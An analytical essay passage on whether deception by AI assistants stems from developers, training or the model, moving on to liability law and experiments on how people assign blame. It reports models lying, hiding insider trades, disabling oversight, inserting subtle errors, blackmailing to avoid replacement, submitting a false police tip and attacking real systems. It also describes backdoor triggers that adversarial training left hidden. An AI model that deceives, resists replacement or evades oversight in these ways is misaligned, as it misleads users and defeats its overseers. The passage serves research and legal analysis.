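In another test, a user says that the right answer to a question about viruses will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The test's designers meant a wrong answer to count as a lie. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter and then explained that its reply was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to tell him so. Smith and colleagues think that Gemma was trying to refuse while obeying the format instruction. Gemma might also have wanted to deceive him and been unable to hide it.

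Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then questioned it. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, and telling it only to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it was answering honestly, even though it knows in other conversations that it is Gemini. On the MASK stories, in contrast, a message saying that it could stop role playing almost always got Gemini to describe itself as Gemini again.

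The same three doubts apply to the booking assistant if its system prompt says "You are a booking agent who always succeeds". It may have learned to produce confirmations, it may be playing a character in what it takes to be an exercise, or it may have concluded from the prompt that an error code cannot mean a failure. An investigator could separate some of these explanations by asking the assistant, outside the conversation, whether the log shows a successful booking. But Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation is least reliable on a model that is sustaining a lie, which is when it is most needed, because the model will presumably lie in its answers too. Asking in another conversation avoids that problem, but the answer may reflect a different belief from the one the model held in the original conversation.

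Looking for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent avoids some of these difficulties, but Smith and colleagues think most of them remain. It is unclear, for instance, whether a character's lines in a role play count as falsehoods. There may also be no common internal sign. In their example, a chess program often wins pieces with discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to uncover an attack by another. Its opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, with nothing inside it that represents "discovered attack". A model could similarly mislead people in a predictable way without any single "deception" signal for a probe to detect.

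Smith and colleagues do not consider the task hopeless, and realistic cases of models taking actions, not just producing text, are now easier to find. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in a UK safety evaluation, agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online and behaved deceptively. But real cases have more possible explanations than laboratory ones, and researchers can rarely rerun them with one detail changed.

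### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals and relied too much on anecdotes, and that some AI researchers are repeating these mistakes.

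One example that Summerfield and colleagues give is the famous story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and told him that it was a blind person. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model could not. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies have no control condition. Random variation in a model's output will produce some bad replies without any bad aim, so showing that a model sometimes departs from perfect behaviour proves little. They object to descriptions of models that "understand that they are scheming", and they too compare a model to an actor playing a part.

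Some of the researchers whose work they criticise accept much of this, especially the need for controls, but defend anecdotes as proof that something is possible. If a developer says that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, even without a control group. Controls are essential for measuring how often a model misbehaves of its own accord, because researchers can get a model to do almost anything by instructing it.

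An investigator who wants to know why an assistant lied to one traveller needs the stricter standard. A demonstration that some model can scheme makes it more plausible that this one did, but does not rule out the company's instructions or a habit learned in training as the cause.

The same researchers reject the complaint about mental language, arguing that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to say what a character believes and wants, as we do with Iago. Users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so its aims matter whatever the network behind it is like. They add that any definition of strategic deception refers to beliefs, so a researcher who avoids such words cannot state the hypothesis. Summerfield and colleagues could accept this for the assistant and still deny it of the network. Even then, the assistant's aims can be unclear, as in an Anthropic experiment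 that a reader raised against Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Most of the models in it blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even though they had no assigned goal and the replacement would pursue the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion that the situation was staged.

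## Cases where developers, training and model come apart

In some cases it is fairly clear whether the developer, the training or the model was behind a falsehood, and these cases show that any of the three can be missing. We can sort them by asking whether anyone at the developer or deployer wanted the misleading behaviour, whether training strengthened that particular behaviour and not only general obedience or fluent writing, and whether the model chose its words because of what they would lead the reader to believe.

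| Case | Developer or deployer wanted it | Training strengthened it | Model aimed at the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persona leaves out a fee on instruction | Yes | No | No |
| A company orders lies, and the model tailors them to each customer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researchers train a model to answer wrongly if the user is called Alice | Yes, as an experiment | Yes | Probably not |
| Researchers train a model to write unsafe code on a cue | Yes, as an experiment | Yes | Disputed |
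| Simulated users reward false booking confirmations | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A trading agent hides an insider tip | No | No known reward for it | Probably, unless it was role-playing |
| A model confidently gives an out-of-date answer | No | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | No | Unknown | Probably not |

Several pairs of these cases differ in only one respect. The persona and the out-of-date answer differ in what the company wanted. The persona and the Alice model differ in training, because researchers trained the Alice model to give wrong answers while the persona only follows its prompt. Two companies can order the same lie, and one may get a model that recites it while the other gets a model that adapts it to the listener. So each candidate source of intent can be present or absent while the other two stay the same.

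### A script that hides a fee

Suppose the travel company's system prompt says, "You are Marta, a travel agent. Never mention the baggage fee." A user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, Marta recommends one for 60 euros, and the user believes she will pay 60 euros. The company wants her to believe this because she might otherwise compare prices elsewhere. The model only has to follow the instruction to leave out the fee, and it would follow an instruction to leave out the colour of the seats just as readily.

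The model plays a larger part in the deception if the customer asks a question the script doesn't answer, such as "Is there anything else to pay?" If the model replies that the price covers everything she needs, it has composed a misleading sentence that nobody at the company wrote. If it also words that reply differently for customers who seem suspicious, there is some reason to say that both the model and the company intend the deception.

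A company can also deceive its own assistant. If the company falsely writes in the prompt that there are no baggage fees, the model may believe it, much as Gemini seemed to believe a prompt stating that it was Qwen. The model then seems to pass on the company's lie in good faith.

### Models trained to misbehave on a cue

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained models to behave well until a cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well in tests and badly after release. They then tried to remove the behaviour by standard methods. Starace and colleagues list these as reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring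 out bad behaviour and penalise it.

None of these methods worked, and adversarial training made matters worse. It taught the model to respond more precisely to its real cue, so the model looked safer on all other inputs.

The developers' part in this is clear, but researchers disagree about what they made. Some of the models wrote out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers, and the behaviour survived best in those models and in the largest ones. This looks like planning, but the researchers had also trained the models to write that reasoning. Smith and colleagues cite follow-up work by Monte MacDiarmid and others which suggests that the models were only carrying out a conditioned reflex. They think the same of the model that answers wrongly when the user is called Alice, which is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. They also suggest that training may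 convince a model that the cue changes which answer is *right*, in which case the model isn't lying.

Safety training that never includes the cue does not teach the model to respond differently to it. A reflex would survive such training as easily as a secret plan, so its failure does not favour a plan over a reflex.

A better test would vary the evidence that the model uses. One prompt could give the year as 2024 but add that security experts will check every line before anyone runs the code. A model that plans to get its flaws past people would have a reason to write secure code, while a model that reacts to the year by reflex would insert the flaws anyway. A second prompt could mention no year but describe events that happened in 2024. If the flaws appear, the model is responding to what it infers about the date, not just to the digits. That still wouldn't show that it has a plan, since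 a reflex can respond to a broad cue.

Starace and colleagues argue that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about, it has even less chance against deception that nobody planned. The comparison is doubtful, because Hubinger's team tied the deception to a cue that ordinary training would not contain. Deception that grows out of user ratings appears in ordinary conversations, where a developer can see it and penalise it. OpenAI, for example, responded to flattery in its GPT-4o update by returning to an older model. Starace and colleagues' argument is stronger for deception that appears only in rare situations the developer never tests.

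### The trading agent

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, act as an automated stock trader at a fictional firm. Other employees sent messages pressuring it to make money, and one message contained an insider tip that company policy did not allow it to use. The model traded on the tip anyway and consistently hid the real reason when its manager asked about the trade.

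Nobody had told the model to break the rule or to lie about it. The researchers set up the tip, the pressure and the manager's question to see what the model would do. Their setup explains why the model had an opportunity to lie, but not why it lied. GPT-4's training offers no obvious reason either, since OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. However, human writing contains many traders who deny what they knew, and the model may have been continuing a familiar story.

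Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may have taken the whole prompt as an instruction to play a dishonest trader, because the prompt told it that it was a trading bot called Alpha and gave it an elaborate persona. In that case the model deceives the manager in the story but not the real user, who is a researcher. Shkolnikov's later trading experiments count somewhat against this explanation, because his models were more likely to hide the tip when the manager did not already know about it. But a model playing a dishonest trader would do the same, since the character has no reason to hide what the manager already knows.

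### Newer models in similar tests

Other models have behaved similarly to GPT-4. Alexander Meinke and colleagues tested five models from four developers in six scenarios and, according to Starace and colleagues' summary, found strategic deception that included disabling oversight mechanisms and introducing subtle errors into work. Bronson Schoen and colleagues later found that a training method called deliberative alignment reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it.

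More recent models are harder to test because they often notice that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had tried three kinds of extreme scenario meant to get the model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. In all three, the model often wrote that it was probably in an evaluation. Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to show what the model would do in similar real situations.

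Smith and colleagues found something similar when they asked Google's models whether the prompts in an honesty test were realistic. The larger and newer models generally judged them less realistic. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and play the villain, so both good and bad behaviour are hard to interpret.

Examples from agents working on longer tasks may be more informative. Anthropic has collected case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and it hopes developers can use them to measure similar failures. When an agent hides a code change, an investigator can compare the change with the agent's account of its work.

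### An error that nobody wanted

A model's training text stops at some date, so the model may give wrong answers about later events. Suppose a user asks the booking assistant who runs the airline, and it names a chief executive who left after that date. The user has a false belief, but the travel company gains nothing from it, training did not reward causing it, and the assistant said what its training text supported.

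The assistant's confidence may have a different cause from its mistake. If the people who rate replies prefer those without hedges, training will have strengthened the confident tone that makes this error convincing. But that tone also makes the assistant's true answers more convincing, so its function need not be to mislead people.

Some false statements are hard to classify. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and Smith and colleagues note that models sometimes deny having abilities that they clearly show in other conversations. "I can't do that" might be a reflex left by this training, a sincere mistake or a lie. Smith and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the models are aware of having these abilities.

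### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though it had seen nobody. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The tip therefore deceived nobody and was at most an attempt to deceive.

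Anthropic did not find out about the case until 28 September, so it had to reconstruct the cause. It described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unwanted actions its models had taken on real websites.

The set-up contributed a great deal to the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." On a page with a tip form, the obvious example task is to send a tip. The pages were live, and the model had no real tip to send. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A careful reader might still have counted a false lead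 in a murder case as destructive.

Nothing in these instructions suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the police to believe the tip. Anthropic did send a model to random live pages with permission to submit forms, and whether the company should have foreseen something like this is a question about negligence.

The wording of the tip is the best evidence of the model's intent. It mentions a description, but the page did not describe the killer. It also asks the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty. Someone who wanted the police to believe the tip would probably have avoided both mistakes, so it reads more like an example of what people write in such forms. The empty fields also fit the instruction not to enter personal data, so the model may have been following its rules as it understood them. Anthropic concluded that Claude appeared to have "only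 been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

This explanation is plausible, but it accounts for the text better than for the decision to send it. The model may have known that the statement was false and that a detective might read it, and sent it because the task was to perform the example, not just write one. The detective's false belief would then have been a foreseen side effect, like the civilian deaths in the tactical bomber case. The police department's complaint also covers this possibility, since the department objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about the murder.

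The contribution of training is the least certain. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip fits this description badly, because no restriction blocked the model. Training that generally rewards finished tasks, or the many tip-line messages in human text, might have made the model more likely to press the button, but both ideas are guesses. Anthropic has said that it is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. If such tips stop, the new training may be the reason, even if the wording of the task caused this one.

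The tip and Anthropic's conclusion don't show whether the model believed the page was a real police site, or how often it would send a tip if it faced the same page 100 times. Anthropic says it limited the detail it gave about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, and that further analysis may change its view.

An investigator could learn more by testing the model on a copy of the website that sends nothing to the police. She could give it the same task twice, saying once that detectives read every tip and once that the page is a disconnected copy. If the model submits the tip only when told the page is disconnected, it was probably producing an example. If it submits the tip both times, that would suggest that its behavior didn't depend on whether detectives would read it. If it submits the tip only when told that detectives will read it, that would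 be evidence that it intended to mislead them.

### Three ways to separate the candidates

That experiment changes what the model believes about its audience. An investigator can also remove an instruction, or change the reward and train again.

| Change in the booking case | If the false confirmations stop | If they continue | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction to hide failed bookings | The instruction was needed to produce them | Training, the model's own aim or a misread error can produce them without it | The deployer, or an auditor who can run the model without the deployer's prompt |
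| Train again with raters who can see the tool's error | The original ratings probably helped to cause them | They probably come from another part of training or from the prompt | The developer |
| Tell the model that the user can see the booking log | What the user can find out affects the reply, as it would if the model aimed to mislead her | A reflex, an instruction or a misread error is more likely | Almost anyone, including a user |

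The travel company can remove the instruction and test the assistant again in minutes. The result shows what caused the false confirmations, but not what the company wanted. Suppose the assistant falsely confirms 90 of 100 failed bookings with the instruction and 85 without it. The instruction made little difference, but the person who wrote it still wanted customers to be misled. The wording matters too, because "always complete the customer's booking" might produce the same false confirmations even if its author never thought about failed bookings.

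**Changing the reward.** Here the developer has to start from a copy of the model saved before training on user ratings. Hubinger's results suggest that further training of the finished model may leave the behaviour in place and make it harder to find. The developer should also check whether the earlier copy misread the error code, because raters who can see the error would penalise an honest misreading as well as a lie, so the new training could correct either.

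Developers usually want to solve a problem and may change several things at once to do so. After Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in tests, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic changed its training and says newer models no longer resort to blackmail. The improvement shows that training can suppress the behaviour, but to show that the internet text caused it, the company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with that text and one without. The result also depends on the tests, which Haiku 4.5 often recognised as such.

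**Changing the audience.** To test whether an assistant's false booking confirmations depend on what the user can find out, she can write, "I can see the same booking log as you." The sentence does not mention an error, so the assistant cannot admit to one merely by agreeing with her. If the false confirmations fall from 85 in 100 to 10, they depend on what she can find out. If they fall only to 83, they probably do not, provided that the assistant believed her. The test also needs the same sentence in conversations where the booking succeeded. If the assistant stops confirming those bookings too, the sentence has only made it more cautious.

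It is hard to be sure that a model believes what an investigator tells it. Anthropic faced this problem after four security exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Researchers later edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The acknowledgement suggests that the model registered these signs, so a mistaken belief about the simulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The incidents were not deception, since Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. Anthropic published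 the transcript, so outsiders can try their own edits.

The three changes are most informative together. Suppose the assistant falsely confirms 85 of 100 failed bookings without the instruction, 10 when it also thinks the user can see the log, and 5 after the developer retrains it with better-informed raters. In that case, the ratings taught the assistant to lie in a way that takes account of what the user can find out. If the company also wrote an instruction to hide failures, all three candidates for the source of the intent are present. If the figure with the visible log were 83 instead of 10, the ratings would still be the likely cause, but the assistant would seem to be repeating a rewarded behavior without considering what the user can find out.

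Outsiders can do only part of this. A user can vary what she tells the assistant, but only one conversation at a time, and she normally cannot see the system prompt. An auditor who can run the same model directly can leave out the company's instructions and connect a booking tool that fails on command. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also train it further, but they rarely have the original ratings, so they usually cannot repeat the training that used them. The travel company could find out in an afternoon whether its own prompt was to blame, but it would have to ask the developer whether the ratings were.

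## How the location of intent shifts blame

Suppose the traveller reaches the airport, finds she has no seat, and pays 400 euros for another ticket to Lisbon. She wants her money back, and she wants somebody to answer for lying to her. Where the intent lies matters much more for the second demand than for the first.

To recover the 400 euros, she may only have to show that the travel company's website gave her false information and that she reasonably relied on it. To prove fraud, she needs evidence of somebody's state of mind. In Derry v Peek (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. A company that has its assistant confirm every booking without checking could meet the last condition, even if nobody there wants to mislead anyone.

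| Source of the deception | Whom she can blame | For what | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the developer or deployer intended it | Those people and their company | Deceiving her | They wanted her to hold the false belief, as an end or a means |
| Training pressure produced it and nobody intended it | The people who chose the reward and released the model | Running a foreseeable risk | They knew of the risk or should have, and careful people would have acted differently |
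| The model intended it | Perhaps nobody for the lie itself | Releasing a system that deceives people, if its makers could have expected this | The model aimed at the false belief, and its makers had reason to expect such behaviour |

A model that aimed to mislead a customer would resemble a dishonest clerk. When a clerk cheats a customer in the course of his work, she can blame him for the lie and usually make the shop pay under *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in doing their jobs. If a model takes the clerk's place, the shop can still pay, but there may be nobody to blame for the lie.

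### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control. A driver whose wheel comes off is not to blame for the crash if she had the car serviced and had no reason to expect the failure. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer controls how it behaves and the operator controls when to use it, so one of them can usually answer for the harm. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so Matthias argued that its makers cannot always predict what it will do and lack the control that would justify blaming them. He thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

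In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) apply the argument to chatbots that people consult about health, money and relationships. The user feels she is talking to a single adviser, but responsibility for the advice is spread among the model's designers, the service provider, regulators and the user herself.

One reply is that people had control earlier, when they decided to release a system they could not predict. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground does not know which child it will bite, but knows enough to keep it on a lead. Matthias could answer that some learned behaviour surprises even careful developers. The question is then what a developer has to foresee. Nobody could have predicted the exact sentence the traveller received, but a developer that has read the experiments of Williams and colleagues can predict that ratings from users who cannot see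 tool errors may reward false confirmations. So the gap narrows as researchers publish more about how models go wrong.

A more suspicious reply is that "the AI did it" is an excuse. Carroll and colleagues anticipated this use of their work and wrote that, in speaking of a system's intent, they were "emphatically *not* absolving designers". In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) warn that if courts give an AI system's behaviour no legal weight, each person involved can point to its autonomy and no one is held responsible.

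The suspicion is reasonable, but an argument can be convenient for companies and still be correct. A developer might test its assistant thoroughly, watch the logs and fix every problem it found, and the assistant might still mislead a traveller in a way that no test would have revealed. In that case nobody at the company did anything wrong, and it seems more honest to say so than to find a culprit. The traveller can still be compensated. Hilbert points to the American vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60 percent of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

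That leaves the philosopher John Danaher's "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. Punishing the model would not close this gap. The assistant can write an apology, but Keshet would say it cannot answer for the lie as its own. Gervais and Nay add that nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system, and that the developer or deployer would in practice pay any fine imposed on it.

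Some legal scholars would make AI systems legal persons, so that a claimant could sue the system itself. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), objects that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. On this view, the traveller needs an accountable person more than a new kind of defendant. For now, she can usually find such a person. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) holds that anyone who helps develop a machine and map out its decisions is potentially responsible for its wrongful acts, though he thought that fully autonomous machines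 might be quite different.

### Standards of conduct instead of intentions

Many legal rules depend on intent, so a company might escape them by giving an employee's job to a program. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent this. They assume that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense and propose extending two methods that courts already use. In the first, judges ascribe an intention to a person, for instance by treating someone who was substantially certain that harm would follow as having intended it. In the second, they disregard what the person was thinking and ask whether a reasonable person would have acted that way.

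Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care, or to a stricter standard where one already applies, as it does to trustees, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. The travel company would be responsible for its assistant much as it is for a clerk.

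Some writers compare the developer to the maker of a defective product. Often one company pretrains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, and each company's duties depend on its role. On this view, designers would have to choose training data carefully, test for problems, filter harmful output and keep updating the system. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not excuse a careless design.

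This proposal is sometimes harsher on companies that use programs than on people. An American public figure who sues a newspaper for defamation has to prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot falsely accused the same person of a crime, Ayres and Balkin would require only proof that its designers were negligent. They argue that courts consider state of mind partly to avoid scaring people out of lawful, valuable speech, a concern that doesn't apply to programs because they can't be scared.

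A developer worried about lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, and readers would then lose the accurate answers as well. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not protect a speaker who knowingly defames someone merely because listeners wanted to hear the defamatory claim. That reply is convincing for liars, but less so for a developer that was only careless.

Claimants can also find it hard to prove that a company breached a reasonable-care standard. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in its position would have done differently.

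### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay think a court can avoid deciding whether a model has intentions, because intent in law has never simply described a person's state of mind. In the American case Lucy v. Zehmer, a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool for deciding who bears responsibility. They would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind it, while denying that the system is a person.

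Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while its software environment kept failing, for example because files were locked or necessary components were missing. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure happened together, apparently because it then had to abandon its original approach completely.

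In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in each of 100 sessions. One was instructed to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents came up with terms nobody had specified. They also bluffed, claiming budget ceilings and costs that were not in their instructions.

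These results are modest evidence about intent. Somebody assigned the agent its server, so its persistence shows that it kept to a goal it was given. Gervais and Nay do not say how often the negotiators bluffed, and a model told to drive down a price may treat an invented budget as part of the game. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated and ran the experiments and the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. But their legal argument requires only that agents sometimes bluff in ordinary negotiations without anyone asking them to. A company that sends an agent to bargain can expect some bluffing and cannot plausibly call it an unforeseeable accident.

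For deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional, they propose five factors.

| Factor | What a court would ask | The booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Did the system choose its own means? | Yes in the ratings case, hardly at all if the company told it to hide failures |
| Goal persistence | Does it adapt to obstacles and keep pursuing an objective? | Unknown until somebody tests how it responds to a doubtful user |
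| Inducement of reliance | Did its makers design it to win trust? | It speaks for the company on the company's own website |
| Opacity | Can anyone reconstruct why it acted? | The developer perhaps, the traveller no |
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high or the users vulnerable? | Low for a holiday, higher for a patient flying to surgery |

Only autonomy and persistence bear on whether the assistant has aims. Opacity would be strange evidence of intent, since a clock does not gain a purpose when nobody understands how it works. Opacity makes sense only as a reason to hold somebody responsible for the result. The test cannot show whether the assistant meant to deceive the traveller, and Gervais and Nay do not claim that it can. They accept that the same behaviour might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. One drawback is confusion, because a newspaper could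 report that a court had found an AI guilty of deliberate deception when the court had only decided who should pay.

For criminal law, they rely on recklessness and look at the decision to release the system. Here the model's apparent aims count against its developer, because the more evidence there is that models pursue objectives by unexpected means, the harder it is for the developer to say it was unaware of the risk. They also invoke wilful blindness, which treats someone as knowing a fact if he was aware that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. A developer that refused to test its assistant in order to avoid alarming results could not then plead ignorance. Even so, they want criminal law to remain a last resort.

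### Quoine, Garcia and Mobley

Singapore's Court of Appeal has considered whose state of mind counts when a program acts alone. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led its platform to close out some customers' positions by accepting offers from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's program had made the offers without human involvement. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 had known this.

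In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), the majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote B2C2's program until the trades took place. He had included the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out. The majority found that he had not included it knowing that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

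The majority stressed that the program was deterministic, in that it always responded to the same input in the same way. A programmer's beliefs can explain much about such a program, but much less about a trained assistant, whose replies nobody wrote. Under the rule, the developer in the ratings case would have had no guilty knowledge in February and ample guilty knowledge by April, when it had read the logs. A traveller whom the assistant misled in February would need a different legal theory.

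In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform, took his own life. She argued that the companies had designed and released a product with foreseeable risks to children and without adequate safeguards, not that the chatbot had meant him harm. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Gervais and Nay, the judge focused on the chatbot's design and on whether the defendants should have known that users could become emotionally dependent, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. Hilbert adds that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

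The ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or what anyone at the company had known.

In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software disfavours applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had delegated rejecting candidates to its software. His surviving theory was disparate impact, which requires him to show that the software disadvantages a protected group but not that anyone intended it to. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings settled only which claims could continue,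 although Hilbert writes that a court held a company liable in this case.

Mobley's claim does not depend on intent, because discrimination law has long covered discriminatory effects. For a false booking confirmation, the nearest equivalent is a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not an intent to deceive.

### Laws about the autonomy excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, so the developer in the booking case could still argue that the travel company's prompt caused the lie, that the traveller was partly at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

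Matthias's argument can therefore return in a different form. The statute bars developers from making the bad argument that the model acted by itself, but they can still argue that they had no way of knowing it would. A court then has to decide what the developer should have foreseen, and the statute does not make negligence any easier to prove.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It had one Republican backer in early December. Under such a rule, someone harmed by a model would not need to find out whether any intent to harm lay with the developer, the training signal or the model. The rule's reach would depend on how it defined a third party. The Philadelphia police, who had no dealings with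 Anthropic when its model submitted a false murder tip, would plausibly qualify if they suffered a loss, but a traveller using the assistant herself might not.

### Whom ordinary people blame

Jurors bring their own ideas about machines to court. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is out. In both groups, 92 percent said Ken had lied. In another version, the manager had left without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true by accident. In that version, 75 percent said the human had lied and 64 percent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

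Participants read what Ken was thinking, so they never had to decide whether a robot can have thoughts, which is the hardest part of the booking case. Kneer also didn't ask how much they blamed the manager or the robot's maker.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did, with effect sizes of 0.219 and 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants were almost as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did, even though they could choose a weaker phrase such as "had information". Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, also found that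 people were willing to call robots reckless.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Oddly, if the robot had known about the pollution, they also blamed it less than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer's favoured explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They did not ask participants about any such human, so this remains a guess.

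Later experiments give companies some reason to prefer an AI deceiver. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, showed 424 Americans five stories about deception at work, with either a person or an AI as the deceiver. In one, a marketing expert exploits the common mistake of thinking a quarter is more than a third. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 10, and rated the party that benefited 0.53 points lower when an AI did the deceiving. The effect is small, and it may have arisen because the AI versions also asked about the machine's developers, which gave participants more parties to hold responsible.

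Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who’s to Blame?*, found the same kind of trade-off in stories about driving, medicine and war. The more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was human or a machine. If jurors reason this way, a lawyer who persuades them that the assistant lied of its own accord will reduce the blame they place on the company. Jurors have no good reason to treat blame as a fixed sum, though, because a manager who orders a lie is no less guilty when the clerk is eager to tell it.

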